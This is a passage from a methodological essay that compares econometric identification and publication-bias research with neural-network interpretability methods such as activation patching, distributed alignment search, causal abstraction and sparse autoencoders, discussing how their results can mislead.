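As a result, economists now usually report F, prefer a few strong instruments to many weak ones, and can calculate confidence intervals that remain valid when an instrument is weak. In 1997 Douglas Staiger and James Stock proposed treating an F below 10 as a warning, which became a standard rule of thumb. That threshold may be too lenient. David Lee and colleagues showed in 2022 that with a single instrument, the usual 5% significance test is guaranteed to be accurate only when F exceeds about 105.

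A researcher who overwrites an activation has no weak-instrument problem, because the activation always takes the value she chose. But the exclusion restriction has a counterpart in network research, since a patch may change the output through a route the network does not normally use.

### Activations that the network never produces

Researchers who patch a network usually want to know how it works without intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, point out that patching can show this only if the patched state is realistic, which researchers often do not check. In some experiments, researchers have multiplied a feature's activation by as much as 15.

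Copying values from real runs does not guarantee a realistic state either. Suppose a component computes two numbers that define a point, and that point always falls within a circle of radius 1 around zero. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first number from the first prompt with the second number from the second prompt gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough patches of this kind will produce an unnatural state unless the natural activations fill a box whose sides line up with the patched numbers. They also found that three common methods, tested on real language models, moved activations further from their natural range than ordinary variation would.

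Such a state does no harm if later layers ignore whatever is unusual about it. To show when it does do harm, they built a small circuit that sorts inputs into class A and class B. Four numbers feed three units, none of which can go below zero, and the circuit chooses A if the units add up to more than zero. A researcher tries to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average difference between the two classes:

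| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the answer to A, but the patch on the first B input works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the answers would conclude they had found how the circuit recognizes class A.

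Grant and colleagues suggest two safeguards. The first is to check which units become active only under the patch, which immediately identifies unit 3. The second is to move the patched activation to the nearest average of natural A activations and see whether the effect remains. The effect disappears in this example, which they take as confirmation that it was an artefact. However, that average lies midway between the two A inputs, and the circuit's total there is also zero. An average of natural activations need not be natural, so checking the units is the more informative test here.

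A patch can also appear to work as intended while changing other behavior in the network. In an extended version of the circuit, a signal from another part of the network normally has to reach 1 before the circuit outputs a third class, C. After the patch, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested the patch only with weaker signals would miss this change.

*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library that automates part of this checking for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. The program records a component's natural activations and measures how far a patched activation lies from their average, allowing for how much they normally vary in each direction:

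D = √((a − μ)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sup>−1</sup> (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, μ is the average, and Σ describes how the activation's values vary together. If the activation has only one value, D is its distance from the average in standard deviations. By default the program flags any D above 2, but D grows with the number of values. An attention head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 values, and if they followed a normal distribution, a typical natural activation would have a D of about √64 = 8. A researcher should therefore base the threshold on the natural activations of the component she is studying.

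The program then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. This label is little help in judging whether the effect is genuine, because a patch on a real mechanism should have a large effect too. The distance check also misses the common case where a researcher copies a head's whole activation from a real run. That activation is natural by itself, and only its combination with the rest of the network may be strange. She has to measure activations in later layers to detect that.

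### A pathway that opens only under the patch

Researchers often patch a direction instead of a whole component, because a model may store a piece of information as a combination of many neurons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can give a convincing but misleading result. They constructed a network that outputs whatever number x it receives, using three hidden units:

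| Unit | Value for input x | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | x | 1 |

Only unit 3 carries x to the output. Unit 1 also contains x but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 could change the output, but it is always zero.

For an input of 1, the units are (1, 0, 1). To make the network behave as if the input were 5, a researcher could copy unit 3 from a run on 5. But she could also patch the direction that combines units 1 and 2 in equal parts. This gives their sum its value from the other run, which is 5, and leaves the difference between them at 1. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is

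0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The patch produces exactly the output she wanted, although the unit that normally carries the input still has its old value. The patched direction is (disconnected + dormant) / √2. The disconnected part differs between the two runs but cannot affect the output. Patching along the combined direction uses that difference to change the dormant part, which can affect the output but otherwise never differs between runs.

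Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. To find where the model stores which name comes first in the sentence, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answer in the way the researcher predicts. They applied DAS to the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for the task, and to the residual stream just after that layer. In the table, a reduction of 100% would leave the two names equally likely on average.

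| What they patched | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers that switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
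| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect when the part of it that cannot influence the output is removed. Such a part can exist because the MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model give the right answer. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they still found a direction that changed the answer, and its effect was even larger. They expect similar directions to exist in most unused MLPs that lie between two components passing information to each other.

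Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the test to unit 3 of the small network, the one that really carries the input. Part of this direction also has no effect on the output, because an opposite change in unit 2 can cancel a change in unit 3. After they removed that part, patching moved the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction would count as an illusion under the test.

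Their figure depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than the original. They expected restoring it to full length to make the apparent illusion worse, but the output then becomes 5, and unit 3 passes the test. The misleading combination of units 1 and 2 also passes, because both directions have the same connected part. If the length is not restored, the misleading direction does better than the genuine one, with an output of 2.6. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot be trusted in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that their labels for the three units are somewhat artificial, because describing the hidden layer with different axes makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one.

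The two groups also interpret the GPT-2 results differently. Wu and colleagues regard a direction that switches 4% of answers as a failure to find anything. They note that the logit difference can fall by half when the probability of the right name drops only from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often share a task, so a component that moves the model halfway to another answer may still matter. Wu and colleagues also object that a second experiment trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, so DAS could succeed without finding anything that applied to other facts.

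They largely agree on the practical question. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the direction in the residual stream gave the predicted answer 70% of the time, compared with 4% for the direction in the MLP. They are right that a dormant pathway is a fact about the network, but a claim about how GPT-2 normally tracks the order of names needs more evidence. The best evidence that the MLP does not normally do this is the −8% result from patching all of it, which does not depend on the disputed test.

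Grant and colleagues tried to make DAS less likely to find such directions by penalizing patched activations that stray from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. In small artificial networks, directions that caused more divergence tended to work less well on new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that the penalty reduces but does not eliminate the risk of activating a hidden pathway.

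### Running the analysis on a random network

Bound, Jaeger and Baker left the analysis unchanged but removed from the data what it was supposed to detect. Neural network researchers can run the same kind of test by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a long list. Researchers often ask a language model to describe the text that activates a feature, then score the description by how well a separately prompted model can use it to pick out the words that activate the feature. A high score suggests that the feature means something.

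Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained model. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared. A random network still treats the same word the same way each time, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words, and such features are easy to describe.

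Features from trained networks may still be meaningful. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random copies mostly kept responding to one or a few. In the smallest model, the scores also distinguished trained from random versions. But a high score alone cannot show that a feature reflects anything the network learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should run such controls routinely. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to the people's emotions. Correcting for the number of tests would have removed that result. The paper focuses more on findings that are stronger than chance but no stronger than those from a random network.

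Suppose a method gives the trained network a score of 0.8. The researcher runs the same method on 99 copies with random weights and counts how many score at least 0.8. The p-value, the probability of so high a score if the trained network were no different from the random ones, is

p = (copies that score at least as high + 1) / (99 + 1)

If none of the 99 does, p is 0.01. An economist can shuffle birthdays in a dataset but cannot build 99 economies with the same institutions and no learned behaviour.

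Complete randomization is less useful for patching. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights should not systematically favour "Mary" over "John", so there is no behaviour to restore or break. Researchers can instead randomize only the part they are investigating, as Makelov and colleagues did with the MLP, to test whether a result depends on what that part learned. They can also compare the finished model with versions saved earlier in training to test whether the result depends on the later stages of training.

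### An audit of what papers disclose

Most of these problems came to light after researchers had already published results that depended on the assumptions. In May 2026 Lin and Liu proposed that researchers state their assumptions in advance, as econometricians do. They mainly object that papers treat validation as identification. A large patching effect shows that the intervention changed the output, not that the change came through the mechanism the paper names. Of the ten papers they read, five used a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without separating these two points, and three separated them only partly. The two that did separate them were both written to criticize existing methods.

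None of the ten papers in this sample or the thirty in the follow-up sample had a section on identification assumptions, but Lin and Liu picked the ten by hand, and the coders judged the thirty from little more than abstracts. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, which gives a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but the coding rules may have been unclear instead. Either 19 or 26 of the thirty papers used validation in place of identification, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

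Lin and Liu also treat Wang and colleagues unfairly. The indirect object circuit has 26 attention heads, including eight backup name movers, which are parallel pathways. Yet Lin and Liu write that the study patched ten heads and never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, even though in their own table they credit the paper with a partial discussion of its assumptions. Makelov and colleagues did not overturn the circuit either, although the audit's account might suggest they did. They studied directions inside a component, while Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads, and they used the published circuit to judge which of their own directions were genuine.

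The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu ask every paper to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only describes an association.
2. Name the identification strategy behind any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each main assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
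5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors could fill such a section with standard phrases, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could fail. The rule would also discourage authors from claiming too much. Joshi and colleagues note that ablating a circuit can show that it affects behaviour on the tested prompts, but not that the behaviour is located only there.

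### A disclosure for one patching study

Here is how the rule might apply to one part of Wang and colleagues' work. The claim is causal. On sentences from their 15 templates, the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on the position of the repeated name, which steers the name movers towards the other name. The estimand is the average fall in the logit difference when those four heads receive activations with the position reversed and the name unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that it fell from 3.55 to −0.99. The identification strategy is to set the four activations by hand and let the later layers respond. It needs at least five assumptions:

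| Assumption | Test | Consequence if the test fails |
|---|---|---|
| The new activations differ from the old ones only in position | Placebo: copy activations from another sentence with the same names in the same positions. The logit difference should hardly change. | Some of the fall comes from disturbing the heads, so position explains less of it. |
| The network could reach the patched state without interference | Compare the residual stream after layer 8 with its values on ordinary sentences, and look for neurons that are active only under the patch. | The result shows what these heads can do, but may not show what they normally do. |
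| The effect passes through the name movers | Repeat the patch with the name movers' queries held at their original values. Most of the fall should disappear. | The heads matter, but the proposed route is wrong or incomplete. |
| The effect is specific to these four heads | Apply the same patch to 999 random groups of four from the other 20 heads in layers 7 and 8. Few groups should have as large an effect. | Many heads carry the position, and the paper should not single out these four. |
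| The logit difference captures the behaviour | Count how often the model's preferred name changes, and check whether other words become more likely. | The claim covers only the model's relative preference between two names. |

The test with 999 groups requires 199,800 patched runs for 200 sentence pairs, which take about three and a half minutes at 1,000 runs a second.

Holding the name movers' queries fixed directly tests the exclusion restriction. Angrist could not run the equivalent test, which would have meant changing men's draft numbers while keeping their military service the same. Makelov and colleagues suspect that backup name movers also use the position signal. If they do, some of the fall would remain even if the claim were broadly right, so before running the test, the researcher should write down how large a remaining fall would count as a failure.

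## Moving from a measured effect to an explanation

The lottery for the bookkeeping course showed that taking it raised compliers' earnings by 600, but not why. The course may have taught skills that employers needed, or employers may have paid more for the certificate because they saw it as a sign of diligence. Either would produce the same 600. If the town trained everyone, the skills would still be useful, but the certificate would no longer make anyone stand out. The mayor can add a few places without knowing which explanation is right, but she needs to know before she trains the whole town.

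Patching leaves a similar gap. It can show that a head adds two points to a logit difference without showing what the head computes.

### What a structural model adds

Economists often predict what a merger will do to prices with a structural model of how firms and shoppers make their choices.

Suppose two firms each sell one breakfast cereal, which costs 40 a case to make. Each firm's sales are

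100 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price)

If each firm maximizes its own profit, each charges 60 and sells 40 cases. If they merge, the new owner charges 70 for both cereals and sells 30 cases of each, because some of the buyers who give up one cereal will switch to the other. Shoppers lose 10 on each of the 60 cases they still buy and about 100 in total on the 20 they no longer buy, so they lose about 700 altogether. The firms' profits rise by 200. An economist can calculate all this, including the effect on welfare, before the merger happens.

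The answer depends on assumptions that she may not be able to check. If merging cut the cost of making a case to 20, the price would stay at 60. If the two firms had secretly been setting prices together, they would already be charging 70. An economist who didn't know their costs and assumed they were competing would infer from that price that a case costs 55 to make, and predict that the merger would raise the price to 77.50. The price would actually stay at 70.

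Aviv Nevo's 2000 study of cereal mergers follows the same steps with real data and a much richer model of demand. Angrist and Pischke praise its care but find it hard to see which features of the data produce the result. They prefer Justine Hastings's study of a takeover in California, where the oil company ARCO acquired Thrifty, a chain of independent petrol stations. Hastings compared stations near a Thrifty with stations that had none nearby. Prices in the two groups moved together before the takeover, and afterwards they rose at the stations near a Thrifty. Another team later failed to reproduce the result with different data. Even if the result is right, it describes a past merger, and regulators still have to predict the effects of new ones.

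Economists can judge structural models by comparing their predictions with what happened. Jerry Hausman and Gregory Leonard did this for a new brand of toilet paper, and found that one of their three models came reasonably close to a direct estimate of the brand's effect on prices. In other studies, simulations predicted ticket prices after airline mergers poorly, and their results for mergers in cereal, motor oil and syrup differed from difference-in-differences estimates. Angrist and Pischke call the record "mixed at best". They add that a model's account of the mechanism has little value if its estimates disagree with estimates that need weaker assumptions.

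### The argument of 2010

The *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published Angrist and Pischke's essay in 2010 alongside several critical responses. Christopher Sims, who had criticized the big macroeconomic models thirty years earlier, also objected to their proposed replacement. He argued that economics is not an experimental science, and that calling something a natural experiment can be a way to avoid difficult statistical problems. Michael Keane thought the new designs conveyed a false sense of certainty, because an estimate from even the best instrument rests on assumptions that nobody can test.

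Nevo and Michael Whinston agreed that researchers need credible variation, but saw it as a complement to structural modelling. Data on past mergers show how firms and shoppers responded to past changes, but researchers need a model to use those responses to predict the effects of a different change. Past mergers are also an unrepresentative sample, since regulators try to block the most harmful ones.

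Angrist and Pischke had already answered earlier versions of these complaints in their essay. They wrote that all evidence comes from a particular time and place, and that adding a general-looking model does not make the evidence more representative. They also argued that good designs can measure more than the effects of narrow policies. In one experiment, Ernst Fehr and Lorenz Goette temporarily raised the pay of randomly chosen bicycle messengers in Zurich. The experiment measured how far people shift their work towards periods when it pays more, a quantity that many structural models need.

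An experiment can also separate two mechanisms. Lenders who charge high interest rates tend to see more defaults, either because high rates attract riskier borrowers or because they make the same borrower more likely to default. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered people loans at randomly chosen rates, then gave some of those who accepted a lower rate than they had been offered. Comparing borrowers who accepted different offers but paid the same rate shows whether high rates attract riskier people, while the effect of the rate itself can be measured among borrowers who accepted the same offer but paid different rates.

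Such experiments weaken the claim that design-based work cannot explain anything, but they don't address Nevo and Whinston's argument. A regulator considering a merger with no close precedent has to extrapolate, and writing down a model at least makes her assumptions explicit. Angrist and Pischke have a stronger argument when they ask for evidence that the model predicts well.

Some economists now get that evidence from experiments. The Mexican programme Progresa paid mothers in randomly chosen villages to keep their children in school. Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a model of parents' decisions without using data on how families responded to the payments. Children who attend school give up wages, so the model could treat a payment for attendance like a fall in the wage a child could earn. In 2006 they reported that the model's predictions were reasonably close to the experimental results.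 They then used it to compare untried payment schedules, and found that moving money from younger to older children would keep children in school longer at a similar cost.

In 2012 Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago used the experiment to help fit a model of the same programme. This makes better use of the data, but the experiment can no longer serve as an independent check on the model. Raj Chetty suggested in 2009 that economists can often avoid a full model by using theory to identify the few responses that determine welfare, and measuring only those. In the cereal example, prices and sales before and after the merger are enough to calculate the shoppers' loss, regardless of how the firms set their prices.

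### Testing an algorithm against a network

Researchers can write down every multiplication that a neural network performs, but nobody can understand the result. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) compares the problem to studying the weather or an economy, where researchers group many small variables into a few large ones. Inflation, for example, summarizes millions of prices.

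Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a summary is accurate. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to some of the network's activations, and checks whether changing those activations has the same effect as changing the variable. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two to get a subtotal, then adds the third.

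Given 1, 3 and 5, the algorithm gets a subtotal of 4 and an answer of 9. Given 4, 5 and 6, it gets a subtotal of 9 and an answer of 15. If the researcher repeats the first calculation but replaces its subtotal with the one from the second, the answer should be 9 + 5 = 14. She then finds the activation that she thinks holds the subtotal, copies its value from the network's run on 4, 5 and 6 into its run on 1, 3 and 5, and sees whether the network outputs 14. This is activation patching with a prediction made in advance, and researchers call it an interchange intervention. Other results would point to other hypotheses:

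| What the copied activation holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Sum of the first and third | 10 + 3 = 13 |
| Sum of the last two | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| The first number only | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 |
| The final answer | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 9 |

An output of 12 fits two of these hypotheses, so she would need another pair of inputs. Copying the activation from a run on 4, 5 and 7 would give 13 if it holds the sum of the last two numbers, and 12 if it holds only the first.

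Interchange-intervention accuracy measures how often the predictions come true:

accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (swaps tested)

If the accuracy is 1 for every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that matching. Researchers can usually test only a sample of swaps. A network that adds perfectly can still score badly, because it may get the right answers by some other method.

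Partial scores need a baseline. If a variable has only two values, such as singular and plural, and the researcher draws inputs at random, about half the swaps replace a value with the same value. The algorithm predicts no change for those swaps, so an activation that has no effect on the output would score about 0.5.

Because researchers can measure and set activations exactly, Geiger and colleagues think they can hold claims about a network's structure to a very high standard of falsification. A single run can refute a wrong explanation, as an output of 13 would refute the proposed algorithm, but more than one explanation may survive the tests.

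### More than one explanation can pass

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function of two inputs that gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A programmer could write it in at least two ways:

(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

The two formulas always give the same answer but calculate different intermediate values. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which is small enough to search thoroughly.

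They began by looking for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR with everything else removed, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as "and" and "or", that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 altogether. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting with the two formulas and searching for activations that matched the formulas' intermediate steps. They found 159 matchings with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 1, including some for each formula.

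Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, although the search covered only the sparser circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect matching. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions.

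These totals somewhat overstate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there is little evidence to rule anything out. A language model handles vastly more inputs, but it also has vastly more parts in which to find an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognizes handwritten digits. They accept that results from toy networks may not carry over to language models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears should explain why.

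The economist with one price and one quantity for wheat had a similar problem. Countless pairs of equations fitted her data, and she needed a drought to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues had already made all the interventions that the standard tests call for, but many explanations remained.

### A flexible enough match fits anything

The results also depend on how freely a researcher may match variables to activations. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often transform the activations, swap part of the result, and transform back. Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and Wu disagreed about, allows only linear transformations, which replace activations with weighted sums of activations. But the definition of causal abstraction does not require the transformation to be linear.

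Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on how complicated the transformation can be, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then recover the three numbers from the activations and add the first two itself. When the researcher changes the subtotal from 4 to 9, the transformation only has to return an activation that makes the network output 14, such as the activation for 4, 5 and 5. This works whether or not the network ever computes a subtotal, because the transformation computes it.

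Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random weights, which cannot do the indirect object task. With flexible transformations, these models still reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100% on it. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect score, so the simplicity of the transformation may be better evidence than the score.

Allowing only linear transformations avoids this result, but growing evidence suggests that networks store some information non-linearly, which linear transformations would miss. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers can at least report how well the same kind of transformation performs on a copy of the network with random weights.

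### Features change with the size of the dictionary

Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder do not need to propose an algorithm in advance. They train it first and then work out what the features in its list, often called a dictionary, mean. Training typically minimizes

(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how strongly the autoencoder prefers to use few features. Joshi and colleagues point out that different dictionaries can do about equally well on this measure, so a low value does not show that one of them contains the network's real concepts.

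The number of features the researcher allows also matters. Suppose a network represents a red square by adding a direction for "red" to a perpendicular direction for "square", each of length 1. A small dictionary with one feature for each direction uses both, at a total strength of 2. A larger dictionary may also have a "red square" feature pointing between the two directions, and can use that feature alone at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the larger one has the lower penalty, even though the network built the red square from two parts.

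Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence of this in language models in 2025. They moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had lacked information, while others captured information it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither version is wrong, but a researcher who reports that a model has an Einstein feature should also give the size of the dictionary, and ideally check whether the feature still appears when that size changes.

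### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues organize causal claims using Judea Pearl's ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Subject-verb agreement in English provides a simple example. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher logit than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

| Rung | Question | Evidence |
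|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict whether the subject is plural? | Recorded activations from many sentences |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change the verb? | Patching from sentences such as "The key to the cabinet" |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have written "is" in this sentence if it had represented the subject as singular? | The intervention, plus an account of what that representation is and what stays fixed |

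To test for association, researchers usually train a probe, a simple program that predicts a property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also have picked up a different property. Both nouns in "The keys to the cabinets" are plural, so a probe trained mostly on such phrases to predict the number of the subject could be detecting the number of the nearest noun instead. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed that probes can also score well on labels assigned at random, which they can do only by memorizing them.

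Patching supports the stronger claim that these activations affect the verb, though only in the sentences tested, and other activations may affect it too.

To answer a counterfactual question by Pearl's method, a researcher first infers everything else that determined the original outcome, then changes the cause and works out the result with the rest held fixed. An economist has to guess at much of what determined a worker's earnings. A researcher studying a neural network doesn't have to guess at this step, because the prompt and the weights determine every activation. She still has to decide which activations represent whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and more than one choice may pass her tests.

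Joshi and colleagues also checked how often papers claim more than their methods support. They had Claude Opus 4.5 classify 186 claims from 50 papers by the rung of the method and the rung the wording implied. The wording was on a higher rung in 53.5% of the scorable claims, or 47.0% after they discounted phrases that may be conventional, such as "the circuit". When six other language models repeated the task, their agreement on the wording was only moderate, at 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The coding rules also put verbs such as "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, although many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find the information. The figures therefore measure how easily readers could misunderstand the claims, and do not show that half the findings are wrong.

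### Whether an explanation has to be the only one

Some researchers do not mind having several explanations if the one they use works. Joshi and colleagues attribute a view like this to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who proposed in 2025 that researchers choose a measurable task that would bring them closer to their real goal and judge their methods by success on it. An engineer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests may not care which of two explanations is true if she can use either to achieve that. Méloux and colleagues also take this position seriously, and note that Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its results are useful for prediction and control.

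Angrist and Pischke make much the same argument about economics. Doctors have long prescribed effective treatments before anyone understood why they worked, and incomplete evidence about a mechanism does not invalidate good evidence of an effect.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Whether it does depends on which explanation is right, and the engineer will find out which one was wrong when a new kind of request arrives. Probes built on sparse autoencoder features, for example, have failed when the data changed.

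The pragmatic view is reasonable for uses that closely resemble the tests. For other uses, the researcher should find and test an input or intervention for which the surviving explanations imply different results. This may take seconds in a network, but an economist who wants to know whether employers value the bookkeeping skills or the certificate would need another experiment, perhaps one that teaches the course without awarding a certificate. If a researcher can't devise a test that separates the explanations, she can report what they have in common.

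### Networks whose algorithm is known

Researchers can also check their methods on networks compiled from a known algorithm. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, which translates a short program directly into a transformer's weights. ACDC's perfect results on two tiny networks came from such a test.

Because compiled networks tend to lack the interaction effects found in trained ones, some researchers instead train a network to follow the algorithm. In the Stanford AI Lab's addition example, the network learns to answer 9 when given 1, 3 and 5, and 14 when the chosen activation in that run is replaced with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. This method, called interchange intervention training, pushes the network to keep the subtotal in the chosen place, but training settles most of the other details.

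Even then, components outside the intended circuit may still affect the answer. Rohan Gupta and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by also training their networks so that swapping those components' activations doesn't change the answer. They used the method to build InterpBench, a collection of test networks that resemble naturally trained ones more closely than Tracr's do.

Economists do something similar when they test a statistical method on simulated data, but they can't build a working economy with a known mechanism and then study it as they would a real one.

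Researchers should test a method both on networks built to use a particular algorithm, where it should find that algorithm, and on networks built to solve the same task in another way, where it should not. The first test isn't enough because the transformations that Sutter and colleagues studied would pass it, but would also find any other algorithm a researcher proposed.

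## Measuring uncertainty and limiting selective reporting

A sound method can still produce unreliable findings if researchers use it many times and publish only the results that look interesting. Better research designs did not stop this in economics. Researchers who study neural networks can test thousands of components in an afternoon, so they have even more results to choose from.

### Results that only just pass

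Economists usually judge a result by its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. If a policy has no effect, the t-statistic will still be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time by chance. Economists call a result beyond those limits statistically significant and say that it rejects the null hypothesis, which is usually that the effect is zero. Card and Krueger's estimate of 2.76 extra workers per restaurant had a standard error of 1.36, so its t-statistic was 2.03, just above 1.96.

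Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2018), in *Methods Matter*, collected 13,440 tests from papers that 25 leading economics journals published in 2015. They found too few results just short of the usual significance thresholds, such as a test statistic of 1.96, and too many just beyond them. We would not expect this pattern if economists published everything they found. Researchers may have tried different versions of an analysis until one passed (p-hacking), and journals may have rejected papers whose results fell short (publication bias).

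The problem was worst in studies that used instrumental variables, where Brodeur and colleagues judged almost a quarter of the barely significant claims to be misleading. It was also substantial in difference-in-differences studies, but much smaller in randomized trials and regression discontinuity studies. This may be because researchers who use instrumental variables have more choices to make, including which instruments and control variables to use. In the version published in 2020, which covered 21,740 tests, Brodeur and colleagues found no sign that the problem was shrinking or that the top five journals were free of it.

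### How many significant results are false

The chance that a significant result is false depends on what share of the policies studied have no effect. Suppose economists test 1,000 policies at the 5% significance level. Half of the policies have no effect, and the economists have a 60% chance of detecting the effect of each of the others. On average, they will get 300 correct significant results and 25 false ones (5% of 500), so about 8% of their significant results will be false.

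Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, tried to estimate the real figure. He gathered 2,082 tests behind the main findings of 663 articles, nearly all of which used the designs of the credibility revolution. He kept only significant results and excluded t-statistics above 10, because in such cases researchers often never thought the effect might be zero.

Lang's model assumes that when a policy has no effect, its t-statistic follows a bell curve around zero, so values much above 1.96 are rare. When a policy has an effect, its t-statistic varies around some other value, and Lang assumes that these other values follow an exponential distribution, in which large ones become rare only gradually. A steep drop in the number of published results just past 1.96 therefore suggests that many published results come from policies with no effect.

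The simplest version of the model implied that 9.6% of the significant results were false. But its estimate of how many tested policies had real effects fell from 55% to 33% when Lang dropped the weaker results, which should not happen if the model is right. He therefore allowed for the possibility that journals reject some results that are only just significant, and that economists' standard errors are too small. Several common ways of calculating standard errors do understate the uncertainty in small samples.

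In the fuller model, t-statistics vary 1.64 times as much as they should. A policy with no effect then has a 23% chance of giving a significant result instead of 5%. Applied to 1,000 policies, Lang's estimates imply roughly the following:

| | Policies | Significant results with t below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 610 | 140 |
| Real effect | 390 | 200 |

About 41% of the significant results (140 out of 340) are false. Among results whose t-statistic only just passes 1.96, as Card and Krueger's did, 65% are false. The t-statistic has to reach 5.48 before the chance that there is no effect falls to 5%, and only 18% of the significant results reach that level.

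The 41% estimate has a standard error of 9.4 percentage points and depends heavily on the finding that standard errors are too small. With correct standard errors and the same mix of policies, about 14% of the significant results would be false. When Lang used only one test per article, the estimate was 35%, and he could no longer rule out that the standard errors were correct. The 2025 journal version of Lang's paper has the same headline figures.

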